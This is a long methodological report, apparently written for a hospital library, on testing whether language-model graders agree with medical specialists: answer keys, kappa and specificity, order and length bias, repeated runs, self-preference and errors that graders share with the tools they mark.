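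| Human | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Without a key, both graders were much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Keys they wrote themselves helped little on those questions. This limits the remedy that worked for Zheng and colleagues, which was to have GPT-4 solve each maths problem before marking it. A human-written key removed most or all of the difference. With one, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.63 when marking single answers, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached only 0.52 with its own keys.

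The answer key has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4 answers that an earlier benchmark had supplied as keys for its maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. To measure the effect of such errors, they changed correct keys into wrong ones and looked at questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with the human keys, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with the wrong ones. A slightly wrong key can therefore be worse than none, though a key taken from a different question did less harm.

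On the same questions, answer keys that GPT-4o wrote and people checked gave 0.61, too close to 0.69 to distinguish reliably in this study. The library's specialists may therefore be able to check a model's draft answers instead of writing each one, though if the grader wrote the drafts, this can increase its preference for its own answers.

The models in this study are old, and current ones can answer many more of its questions. The pattern is still a problem for the library, because it most needs help with answers about diseases that a general model may have learned little about. An average over the whole sample can hide the weakness. If a grader can answer 90 of 100 questions and marks those 90 well, its average will be high even if it marks the other ten badly.

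### Graders in specialist fields

Results from professional fields vary widely. The most encouraging come from *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture. Eleven experts marked 925 answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus 89.4% of the time. The experts needed a third person to break a tie between "correct" and "incorrect" on 84 answers, which *QuArch* treats as 90.9% human agreement. That figure slightly overstates how often the experts agreed, since it counts only outright contradictions as disagreement. It still helps in interpreting the model's score, because nobody should expect a grader to agree with experts much more often than they agree with one another.

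Graders have done less well in law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's marks on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from those of the human examiners. *BenGER* (2026) compares graders with legal experts on German law problems. Their agreement on whether an answer should pass (kappa) was 0.60 for 30 answers written by people and 0.40 for 15 written by AI, and the correlation between their marks fell from 0.76 to 0.64. With samples this small, some of the gap could be due to chance. Still, a grader that does well on students' essays may not do equally well on an AI tool's output, so the library should test it on the assistant's own answers.

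The definition of agreement can matter more than the choice of grader. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and models sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. When "correct" and "incomplete" counted as a match, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with people 84.4% of the time and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.9%. On the strict count, agreement was 54.2% for Llama and 68.7% for Claude, a gap that the loose figures don't show.

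Feng and colleagues found that, in medicine, three leading models mostly agreed with physicians on which of four systems was best but not on the order of the rest. None of these figures can replace a test on rare metabolic diseases. They do show that a grader's agreement with experts can range from poor to nearly as high as experts' agreement with each other, and that the field alone doesn't determine how high it is.

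### When the tool knows more than its grader

People buy a specialised tool partly because it has material that a general model lacks. The disease assistant might use a patient registry that isn't public, or a trial published last month. Suppose the trial halves the recommended dose of a drug, and the assistant gives the new dose. A grader that learned the old dose will probably reject this answer and accept a confident, well-written paragraph from a rival tool that gives the old one. The library would then prefer the outdated tool because the grader had marked the better tool's up-to-date answers as wrong.

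A high average can hide this too. Suppose the assistant makes 100 true claims, 90 about familiar matters and ten that rest on the new trial. If the grader accepts 88 of the 90 and five of the ten, it has accepted 93% overall but done no better than chance on the ten that justify paying for the assistant. Krumdick and colleagues expect the same problem whenever the tested system is stronger than its grader, and expect it to grow as the gap widens.

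The obvious remedy is to give the grader the documents. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, gives its grader evidence as it stood on the relevant date and tells it to rely on this evidence more than on the benchmark's sample answer. The library could likewise attach the new trial, so the grader only has to compare the claim with a passage from it.

But if the library sends only the papers that the assistant cited, the grader will miss any contrary trial that the assistant failed to find. The specialists therefore need to add at least some papers they choose themselves. The vendor may also refuse to release its private data, and a hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside model. A model can't verify claims based on material it can't see, so the library would need an expert with access to that material.

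Expert answers help with material outside the grader's knowledge, as *No Free Labels* shows, but they take time to write. The 160 questions in the new part of that benchmark took about an hour each to create, or roughly four weeks' work for one person. Expert answers also go out of date, and they can lead a grader to penalise a tool for a correct answer that the expert hadn't thought of. The instructions in *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, require graders to accept departures from the model solution if they are legally sound. This is fairer, but the grader must again rely on its own knowledge to decide whether an unexpected argument is sound.

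The library should also let the grader answer "cannot tell" and pass those claims to a specialist. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to decline to rate a news site for lack of information, so abstention is possible. The library has to test how well its grader does this. The outdated dose is the dangerous case because the grader has an answer in memory and no sign that it is obsolete.

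The score has to account for claims that the grader leaves unmarked. Suppose the assistant is right on 76 of 80 familiar claims and ten of 20 unfamiliar ones, and the grader abstains on all 20 unfamiliar claims. Leaving them out gives the assistant a score of 95%, but its true accuracy is 86%. If the specialists don't have time to check all 20, they can check a random half and use the share that are right to estimate the rest.

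### The qualifying test

The library can test whether a model is fit to grade by comparing its marks with the specialists' on a validation sample, a random set of the assistant's claims that both have marked. The following procedure combines precautions from several of the studies above.

1. **Fix what is on trial.** The library writes down the model version, the marking instructions, the documents that the grader will see and the kinds of question it will mark. It also sets its pass marks now, before anyone has seen a result. If the instructions need adjusting, it uses other answers for that, because a grader tuned on the validation sample will look better on it than it really is.
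2. **Draw claims at random from the assistant's real answers.** They should come from questions that clinicians would ask. One or two claims per answer are enough, since mistakes in the same answer often have the same cause. Baig and colleagues met a similar problem when one proposal turned up in 40 of 166 candidate pairs, and limited each proposal to ten.
3. **Have two specialists mark every claim separately.** They shouldn't see the grader's marks. They then discuss their disagreements and revise. In TASTE, discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%. The filter has a cost, though, because the claims that experts are unsure about are often the hard ones. The library should report how many claims it left out.
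4. **Run the grader on the same claims, and add some controls.** *GPBam* slips three answers with known quality into each case: the model solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A grader should give the first a very high mark and the others very low ones. If it can't, the library can stop there and save the specialists' time by running this check first.
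5. **Count both kinds of error.** Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. A single agreement figure combines the two.
6. **Break the results down.** The library should look separately at recent findings, at private sources and at questions that the grader gets wrong when asked directly. A category with only five or six claims will show little more than a warning sign.
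7. **Decide what the grader may mark.** It may pass for dosing questions with the label attached, for example, and fail for questions about prognosis.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), an article on financial AI, recommends similar practices: written marking criteria, a fixed version of the grader, comparison with answers that people have rated, and periodic checks by experts. A pass applies only to the set-up that the library tested, so the library needs to test again if the model version changes or the assistant changes substantially.

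### A worked example

Suppose the specialists mark 100 claims and find 72 true and 28 false. The grader accepts 67 of the true claims and rejects 17 of the false ones.

| | True, according to experts | False, according to experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 67 | 11 | 78 |
| Grader rejects | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The grader and the specialists agree on 67 + 17 = 84 claims, or 84%. The other two rates use one column each:

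Sensitivity = 67 / 72 = 0.93

Specificity = 17 / 28 = 0.61

For kappa, the library first works out how often the two sides would agree by chance. The specialists call 72% of claims true and the grader accepts 78%, so chance alone would have both say "true" on 0.72 × 0.78 = 56.2% of claims. Both would say "false" on 0.28 × 0.22 = 6.2%. Together these make 62.3% after rounding, and so:

κ = (0.84 − 0.623) / (1 − 0.623) = 0.58

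The 84% agreement makes the grader look better than it is, because most of the claims are true. A grader that accepted every claim would agree with the specialists on 72% of them and never catch an error. The library mainly wants the grader to catch errors, and this one accepts 11 of the 28 false claims, or 39%. It wrongly accepts more claims than it wrongly rejects, so it accepts 78 when only 72 are true, which makes the assistant look six points better than it is. The library can use the grader's two error rates to correct such a score.

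*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, has the same mix of true and false answers as the invented example. People judged 72% of GPT-4o's answers correct and 28% incorrect. The grader agreed with them 88.3% of the time, only about four points more than in the invented example, but it wrongly accepted just 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. This gives a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.97 and a kappa of about 0.74. The grader tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. A hospital would probably prefer this grader, because a specialist can restore a true claim that it rejected but will never see a false one that it accepted.

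Kappa improves on raw agreement, but it still depends on what share of the tool's claims are true. Suppose the vendor improves the assistant until 95% of its claims are true, and the invented grader keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. The grader's agreement with the specialists would rise to 91%, but its kappa would fall to 0.37. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of true claims, though they can still change if the new version makes subtler mistakes.

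The sample size matters most for specificity, because only the 28 false claims count towards it. The grader rejected 17 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.76, so it might miss most false claims or only a quarter of them. The interval for sensitivity, which is based on the 72 true claims, is 0.85 to 0.97. To estimate specificity to within ten percentage points, the library would need about 90 false claims. At this error rate, the specialists would have to mark around 330 claims to find that many.

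They can easily create some extra false claims by changing a detail in true ones, such as a dose or an age limit. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own, so the library should report results for the planted errors separately.

There is no agreed pass mark. *epistemic-bench* requires a kappa of at least 0.60 before it publishes a score that depends on a grader. The invented grader would narrowly fail, but with only 100 claims, its true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 0.8, so that result is close to arbitrary. A minimum specificity would suit the library better because it directly addresses the risk to patients. If the library had required a specificity of 0.80, this grader would clearly have failed.

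The library could then give the grader the source papers or expert answers and test it again on new claims. It could also try another model, preferably one that isn't closely related to the assistant's own. If neither works, the grader may still be useful for sorting claims. Specialists who read only the 22 claims it rejected would find 17 of the 28 errors with less than a quarter of the work, and they could use some of the time saved to check a random sample of the claims it accepted.

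## Running the grading

Once a model has passed the qualifying test for certain kinds of question, the library can have it mark the assistant's answers in bulk. The work has eight steps:

1. Draw questions from real use, and add some that are hard or unanswerable.
2. Record everything the assistant returns, with the version and date.
3. Split each answer into separate claims.
4. Fetch the sources that the assistant cites.
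5. Remove the product's name.
6. Mark each claim against written rules.
7. Repeat the marking and combine the results.
8. Send doubtful claims to the specialists.

Some choices about how to run the grading can change a score by ten points or more, so the library should make them before it sees any scores.

### Drawing the questions

Exam-style questions can make a tool look much better than it is in practice. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a Chinese-language test of 1,536 physician-written items. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios, and their ranking changed. In those scenarios, they identified the relevant clinical information fairly well (0.770 on average) but rarely matched it to the right evidence (0.165). Stricter marking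 of a longer task may explain part of the drop, but the guideline scores were still too close together to be much use for comparing the models.

Feng and colleagues took their questions from one week of queries to OpenEvidence in June 2026. They left out follow-up messages, queries in other languages and anything that might identify a patient. They then drew 100 queries from each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without, and had Claude Opus 4.6 reword each one slightly. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost) was 25 points on these questions and 14 on questions from HealthBench. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may turn to OpenEvidence for particular kinds of question. Testing it on those questions could favour it, so the library should use questions that its own clinicians have brought to the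 reference desk rather than a log from the vendor.

A few hundred everyday questions may include very few that are hard or that nobody can answer yet, so the library should add some of both. It should score each kind separately, because a combined score depends on the mix. If the assistant gets 80% of everyday claims right and 50% of hard ones, adding one hard claim for every four everyday ones lowers the combined score to 74%. In the running example, the library collects 400 real everyday questions, 60 hard ones and 40 unanswerable ones.

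### Recording what the tool returns

An evaluator can collect answers through a product's programming interface or from its web page, and the better choice is whichever captures what a clinician would see. Feng and colleagues used the programming interface because copying from a web page can spoil the formatting or cut the text short. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of nine AI search and research services, used scripts that operated a browser because the programming interfaces didn't supply all the citations and links.

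The library saves the whole answer with its citations, the date, the settings and the version number if the vendor gives one. It also keeps refusals and error messages, since leaving them out would raise the score of a tool that often fails.

When several tools are compared, one may score highest only because it can search a better collection of papers. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, provides a common search tool that returns only papers from before a fixed date. This helps show which agent makes better use of the same literature, and lets other researchers repeat the test later. But the library is buying the assistant's collection along with its reasoning, so it should leave the assistant's own search on during grading.

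The assistant may also answer the same question differently tomorrow. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same ten prompts 100 times each. Differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for about 34% of the variation in the number of ideas, compared with only 4% for differences between prompts. Answers about drug doses probably vary less than creative ideas, but the library can check by asking the assistant 40 of its questions three times each.

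### Claims, sources and names

Accuracy is easier to grade one claim at a time. "Start at the standard dose and halve it if kidney function is poor" contains two claims, and the second makes no sense without the name of the drug and the group of patients. The person or model that splits the answers has to add that context back to each claim.

The library also has to decide how to combine the grades for individual claims into a score. In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5's deep research mode produced about 142 statements per answer and Gemini's about 24, so pooling all claims lets the longest answers dominate. If one answer has 20 claims, 18 of them true, and another has two claims, both false, pooling the claims gives 82%, while averaging the two answers' scores gives 45%. Clinicians may care more about the share of answers that contain any false claim. If an assistant makes five claims per answer and 95%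 of its claims are true, as many as one answer in four could contain an error.

Next, the library fetches the cited papers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of the web pages cited by the nine services they studied, because paywalls and dead links made those pages impossible to retrieve. A statement whose only support was behind a paywall would apparently count as unsupported. A hospital library subscribes to many medical journals, so it can retrieve more of the cited papers. If it can't get a paper, it should record the citation as "not checked".

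The library should also save the exact passage that supports each mark. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* links every criterion that states a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of its source. A specialist who doubts a mark can then read the passage that supports it.

The grader's access to search should depend on what it is marking. To judge a citation, it should see only the claim and the cited passage, since a claim can be true without that passage supporting it. To judge accuracy, it needs more material, ideally an answer key. If the library has no key and no relevant papers, it can let the grader search. Search results change from day to day and may include the vendor's own pages, so the library should save whatever the grader finds and block the vendor's site.

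Before grading, the library removes the product's name and puts all answers in the same plain format. Feng and colleagues did both, but worried that citations could still reveal which system had written an answer, so they showed citations to only about a third of the physicians. OpenEvidence's win difference for ease of verification was 26 points without visible citations and 60 points with them. Its citations may have been more useful, or some physicians may have recognised the product, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account also favoured its accuracy by a wider margin than those without one (34 points against 23). They may have grown used to its style, which hiding the name doesn't change.

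### One answer at a time or several together

A grader can give each claim a yes or no, score a whole answer on a scale, or compare answers side by side. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested scoring and comparison on the same 403 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer used what was known about the user appropriately and the other didn't. When five models scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs. When the models compared the two answers directly, they chose the right one in 89.0% of pairs.

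Most of that gap comes from ties. Separate scoring gave both answers the same score in 35.9% of pairs, and settling those ties by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about 81%. It scored the wrong answer higher in only about 1% of pairs, while the side-by-side choice was wrong in 11%.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a limit to how reliable separate scores can become, however many questions a test has. The limit was between 0.600 and 0.798, depending on the set-up. For comparisons, even the low ends of two estimates were higher, at 0.824 and 0.934. Changing the instructions from a generic rubric to the template from MT-Bench, the two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues used, raised the limit for separate scores from 0.623 to 0.798.

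Comparisons can also produce a winner when there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. When forced to pick a winner, both models often changed their choice when asked again. Allowing ties should prevent some of these arbitrary verdicts.

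Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, go further and call grading answers in isolation "subpar". They had Llama 3.3 70B grade answers from 11 models as "great", "ok" or "bad", either all together or one at a time. The 11 models' grades were more alike when Llama graded one answer at a time. That comparison doesn't show which grades were more accurate, and a wider spread can exaggerate the differences between models. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the model graders reported larger gaps between systems than the physicians did.

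The library should choose the grading format based on what it wants to know. A tool can win most comparisons and still get three claims in ten wrong, so clinicians can't learn from comparisons how often the assistant is right. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) similarly treats separate marking as particularly important where an absolute score matters, such as in education. The library therefore marks accuracy one claim at a time and uses comparisons for looser qualities.

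| What the library wants to know | Format | What the grader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | True, false or cannot tell | The claim in context, with an answer key or papers |
| Does the source support it? | Yes or no | The claim and the cited passage |
| How confident does the answer sound? | A scale with an example for each point | The answer alone |
| Which of two tools is clearer? | Side by side, with ties allowed | Both answers, in both orders |

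Yes-or-no items have also done well when checked against experts. In the Chinese clinical test, automated grading agreed closely with the majority of three physicians on 1,296 judgements about single criteria, with an F1 score of 0.930 averaged over the possible verdicts. Agreement was lower on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, which takes more clinical judgement.

The written rules should settle borderline cases in advance. For example, they might count a correctly rounded dose as true, but an adult dose given for a child as false. Code can apply some of the rules. Bragg and colleagues used code to grade five of their 11 tests and models to grade the other six.

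The grader also needs enough time to reason. Feng and colleagues ran their graders on a "minimal" thinking setting, which may partly explain why the graders matched the physicians so poorly.

### Order, length and wording

A grader may favour whichever answer comes first. In *PersEvalBench*, swapping the two answers changed the choice in nearly one pair in ten. If the library always showed the assistant's answer first, this preference would help the assistant every time. Randomising the order stops the preference from favouring either product but leaves some noise. Grading each pair in both orders is better, because the library can then count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

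Length is harder to deal with, because experts respond to it too. Feng and colleagues split the physicians' accuracy ratings by whether a system's answer was longer or shorter than its rival's:

| System | Win difference when shorter | Win difference when longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +17 | +36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −21 | +7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −26 | +6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −23 | +2 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may account for some of its poor results. A grader could therefore agree with physicians partly because both prefer longer answers. But a longer answer may also earn a better mark because it includes something useful.

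The library can test whether length alone affects the marks by making some answers a third longer without adding facts. If the marks rise, the grader is rewarding length. Marking single claims avoids much of the problem, since each claim is short. The same test works for fluency, which can also influence experts. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that physicians' ratings in the study by Vishwanath and colleagues would favour general models because those models write more fluently.

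Small changes in the instructions can also matter. Gooen cites a 2024 study in which formatting alone changed the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an old, small model, by up to 76 percentage points. A five-day project on the wording of alignment tests, *In other words*, found signs that rephrasing still affects leading models, but its results were too noisy to support much more.

The library can measure this effect on its own grader by writing five versions of the marking instructions and running each on the same 100 claims. If the share of accepted claims stays between 78% and 82%, the wording hardly matters. A range of 70% to 88% would suggest that the rules are too vague. At least one version should ask whether the claim is false, in case the grader tends to answer "yes" to whatever it is asked.

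Planted errors can reveal problems during the run. The library mixes 50 false claims into each large batch and leaves them out of the score. If the grader rejects 45 of them in the first batch and only 30 in the last, something has changed. The company behind the grader may have updated the model, for example. The library should stop and find the cause before it trusts the later marks.

### What repetition can fix

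A grader may accept a claim on one run and reject it on the next, so the library should mark each claim several times. *Opinion fuzzing* (Gooen, December 2025) suggests a broader version of this, in which an evaluator puts a question to several models in 4 to 20 different wordings and asks them to answer as different people, such as an expert or a sceptic. The evaluator then studies how the answers vary instead of only averaging them. In Gooen's invented example about American solar power, asking whether a target is "achievable" raises the estimated probability by about 12 points, an effect that a plain average would hide.

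The evidence for averaging comes from forecasting contests. In one contest for AI forecasters in late 2024, 76% of prize winners called a model repeatedly and took the median or mean. The top performer combined three runs of GPT-4o with five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. These results don't show that averaging improves grading. Gooen says the simulated people still need testing, and for purely factual questions he recommends looking up the answer instead.

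Grading each claim several times is fairly cheap. At the prices Gooen lists, 400 short calls cost between about $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model. Grading about 2,000 claims three times each would cost about $60 at the higher rate, though attaching long papers would cost more.

More runs reduce random variation but not bias. On a scale from 0 to 100, let b be the grader's bias, meaning how far its average mark is from the correct one. Let s be the standard deviation of its marks from run to run, and k the number of independent runs. The typical error of the average mark is:

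Typical error = √(b² + s²/k)

With a bias of 6 points and a standard deviation of 10, the typical error is 11.7 points for one run, 7.8 for the average of four runs and 6.3 for the average of 25. Averaging more runs can't bring the error below 6, because every run has the same bias.

With yes-or-no marks, repeating the grading can make errors more likely. If a grader accepts a particular false claim in one run out of five, a majority vote of three runs will accept it only about 10% of the time. But if the grader has learned an outdated dose and accepts it in nine runs out of ten, the majority vote will accept it 97% of the time. Close agreement between runs shows only that the grader is consistent. Gooen warns of the same problem when evaluators use several models, which may agree closely on a wrong answer because they learned from similar data.

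Repeating a run also helps only if the results can differ. Feng and colleagues set their graders' temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. At that setting, repeated runs would mostly return the same marks, so the library would have to change the wording or the order to learn anything new.

Grading each claim several times also helps the library decide which claims its specialists should see. They mark every claim on which the grader answers "cannot tell", then as many claims with split votes as they have time for, starting with those about doses. The library records their marks separately, because the error rates from the qualifying test would no longer describe the score if the specialists' marks replaced some of the grader's. The specialists should also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, since these can be wrong too.

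### Two audits in detail

*DeepTRACE* applies most of this procedure to real products. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used 303 questions from an earlier study of people using AI search. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135, and the other 168 were debate questions with a slant, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. The nine services tested gave 2,727 answers. GPT-5 split the answers into statements, set aside those that didn't address the question, and judged whether each source supported each statement. This took about 80,000 judgements.

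The table shows results for six of the services as of 27 August 2025. An answer to a debate question counted as one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against.

| Service | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
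| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

Two people checked GPT-5's grading by judging whether a source supported a statement in 100 cases. Their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5's. If about half the statements were supported, GPT-5 and the people agreed on about 81 of the 100 cases. This is accurate enough to separate 12.5% from 97.5%, but not to rank Copilot's citations above Perplexity's. The correlation also doesn't show whether GPT-5 was too strict or too lenient, or whether it made more mistakes on some services than on others. GPT-5 also rated how confident 100 answers sounded, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with people's.

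GPT-5 also graded products built on GPT-5, and one of them came first on all three measures. Self-preference can't easily explain the whole result, because GPT-5 web search had the least accurate citations in the table. Still, a second grader from another company would have been a useful check.

Some of the numbers also look doubtful. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer. If 58% of those were accurate, a typical answer should have had three or four citations that supported a statement. But if 97.5% of statements were unsupported, the average answer had less than one supported statement. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. The products have changed since then, so the audit is now more useful for its method than for choosing a product.

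Anthropic's November 2025 test of political even-handedness relied more on checking one grader against another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded replies from six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader gave three other models higher scores than itself, which is mildly reassuring about self-preference.

Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts. The two graders' overall scores for the models correlated at 0.86 on even-handedness, 0.76 on acknowledging opposing views and 0.82 on refusals. With so few models, one very low scorer, such as Llama 4 here, can produce a high correlation by itself. The graders also disagreed more about Llama 4's even-handedness than about any other model's.

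The evidence from human raters is weaker. Anthropic reported how often the graders agreed with each other and how often human raters agreed with each other, but not how often the graders agreed with people. That missing comparison matters because two models could agree almost perfectly while applying the same mistaken idea of fairness.

Anthropic ran the Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their standard instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. It has found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness, so some of the differences between models may come from the instructions.

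### The library's first result

The library asks the assistant its 400 real questions and splits the answers into 2,080 claims. The grader receives each claim with the cited passage and any papers the specialists have added. It marks every claim three times, with different wording each time. It answers "cannot tell" on 80 claims, which go to the specialists. It accepts 1,600 of the remaining 2,000 claims and rejects 400, by majority vote. The assistant's raw score is therefore 80%, before correction for the grader's mistakes.

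## Choosing graders that do not share the tool's mistakes

Mistakes that the assistant shares with its grader may have inflated its raw score of 80%. This risk is widespread because vendors build many niche tools on a few leading models, and buyers choose graders from the same few. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a GPT-based grader may give high marks to clinical text containing errors that GPT models systematically miss.

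A standard formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of AI models, gives the size of the problem. Take a set of yes-or-no questions. Let p be the share that the assistant gets wrong, q the share that the grader would get wrong, and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Then:

Share both get wrong = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

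Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20% of the questions and the grader on 10%. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), both are wrong on 2% of the questions, so the grader shares one in ten of the assistant's mistakes. If r = 0.5, both are wrong on 8%, and the grader shares four in ten. The grader is 90% accurate in both cases, so its test accuracy doesn't show how many of the assistant's mistakes it shares.

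A validation sample reveals shared errors, because they lower the grader's specificity on that tool's claims. But specialists' time is scarce, so the library needs some idea of which graders are worth testing. It also can't assume that a grader with high specificity on one tool will do as well on another built on the grader's base model.

### Three routes to the same mistake

A grader and a tool are most closely linked when they share a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. This doesn't prove that the two products share a model, but a buyer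 who relied on the brand names would have assumed they were independent. A niche tool's search and data will change some of its answers, so it probably won't match its base model this closely.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the copies against one another. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the copies trained on their own answers, with an average bias score of 23.6% for Mistral and 27.9% for Qwen. A score of 24% would mean, for example, that a copy won 62% of comparisons when the judge was the model that wrote its training answers and 38% when the judge was the other model.

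The effect isn't universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. It grew with the share of training text that came from the judge and was strongest on subjective questions. A buyer will find training on the judge's text harder to detect than a shared base model, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

Unrelated companies also train on much of the same public text, including its mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten features of 300 writing systems, a subject about as specialised as rare metabolic diseases. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 items, or 5.7%. Shared training data is the most likely cause, but the overlap alone doesn't prove it. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared 105 models' answers, attributes the gap between a model with typical answers and one of the most unusual models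 to training after the base model.

### Higher marks for similar models

Even models with no known link share many errors. In the test of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. In that second set, coming from the same company raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8.

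Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used this way overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. The baseline method has this weakness when no outcome will settle the question.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested models as graders of other models' answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They scored the multiple-choice responses against known answers to measure how accurate each model was and how much its mistakes resembled each grader's, after allowing for chance. Nine graders then marked the free-text responses as right or wrong without an answer key.

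Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice form of the questions (51% to 41%). Across all graders, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the grader averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate graders and also deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader.

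Goel and colleagues call graders' higher marks for similar models affinity bias, but this can happen without favouritism, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as correct whoever wrote it. The study can't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody made a model less similar while keeping its ability the same.

### Self-preference and deserved marks

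Research on self-preference began with the narrower worry that a model might recognise its own writing and reward it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that three models could pick out their own text more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion.

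A strong model may deserve the high mark it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by subtracting an estimate of the answer's true quality from that mark. For open-ended tasks, the estimate came from other models, which can also be wrong.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) avoided this difficulty by using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. It looked at cases where either the grader or a rival was right, but not both. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when only the rival's answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer.

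Defending a mistake isn't necessarily self-preference either, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise the right solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checking whether the grader still preferred the wrong answer to the right one. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer about 65% of the time and the substitute about 42% of the time. Only the difference of 23 percentage points is evidence of self-preference. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates were almost the same.

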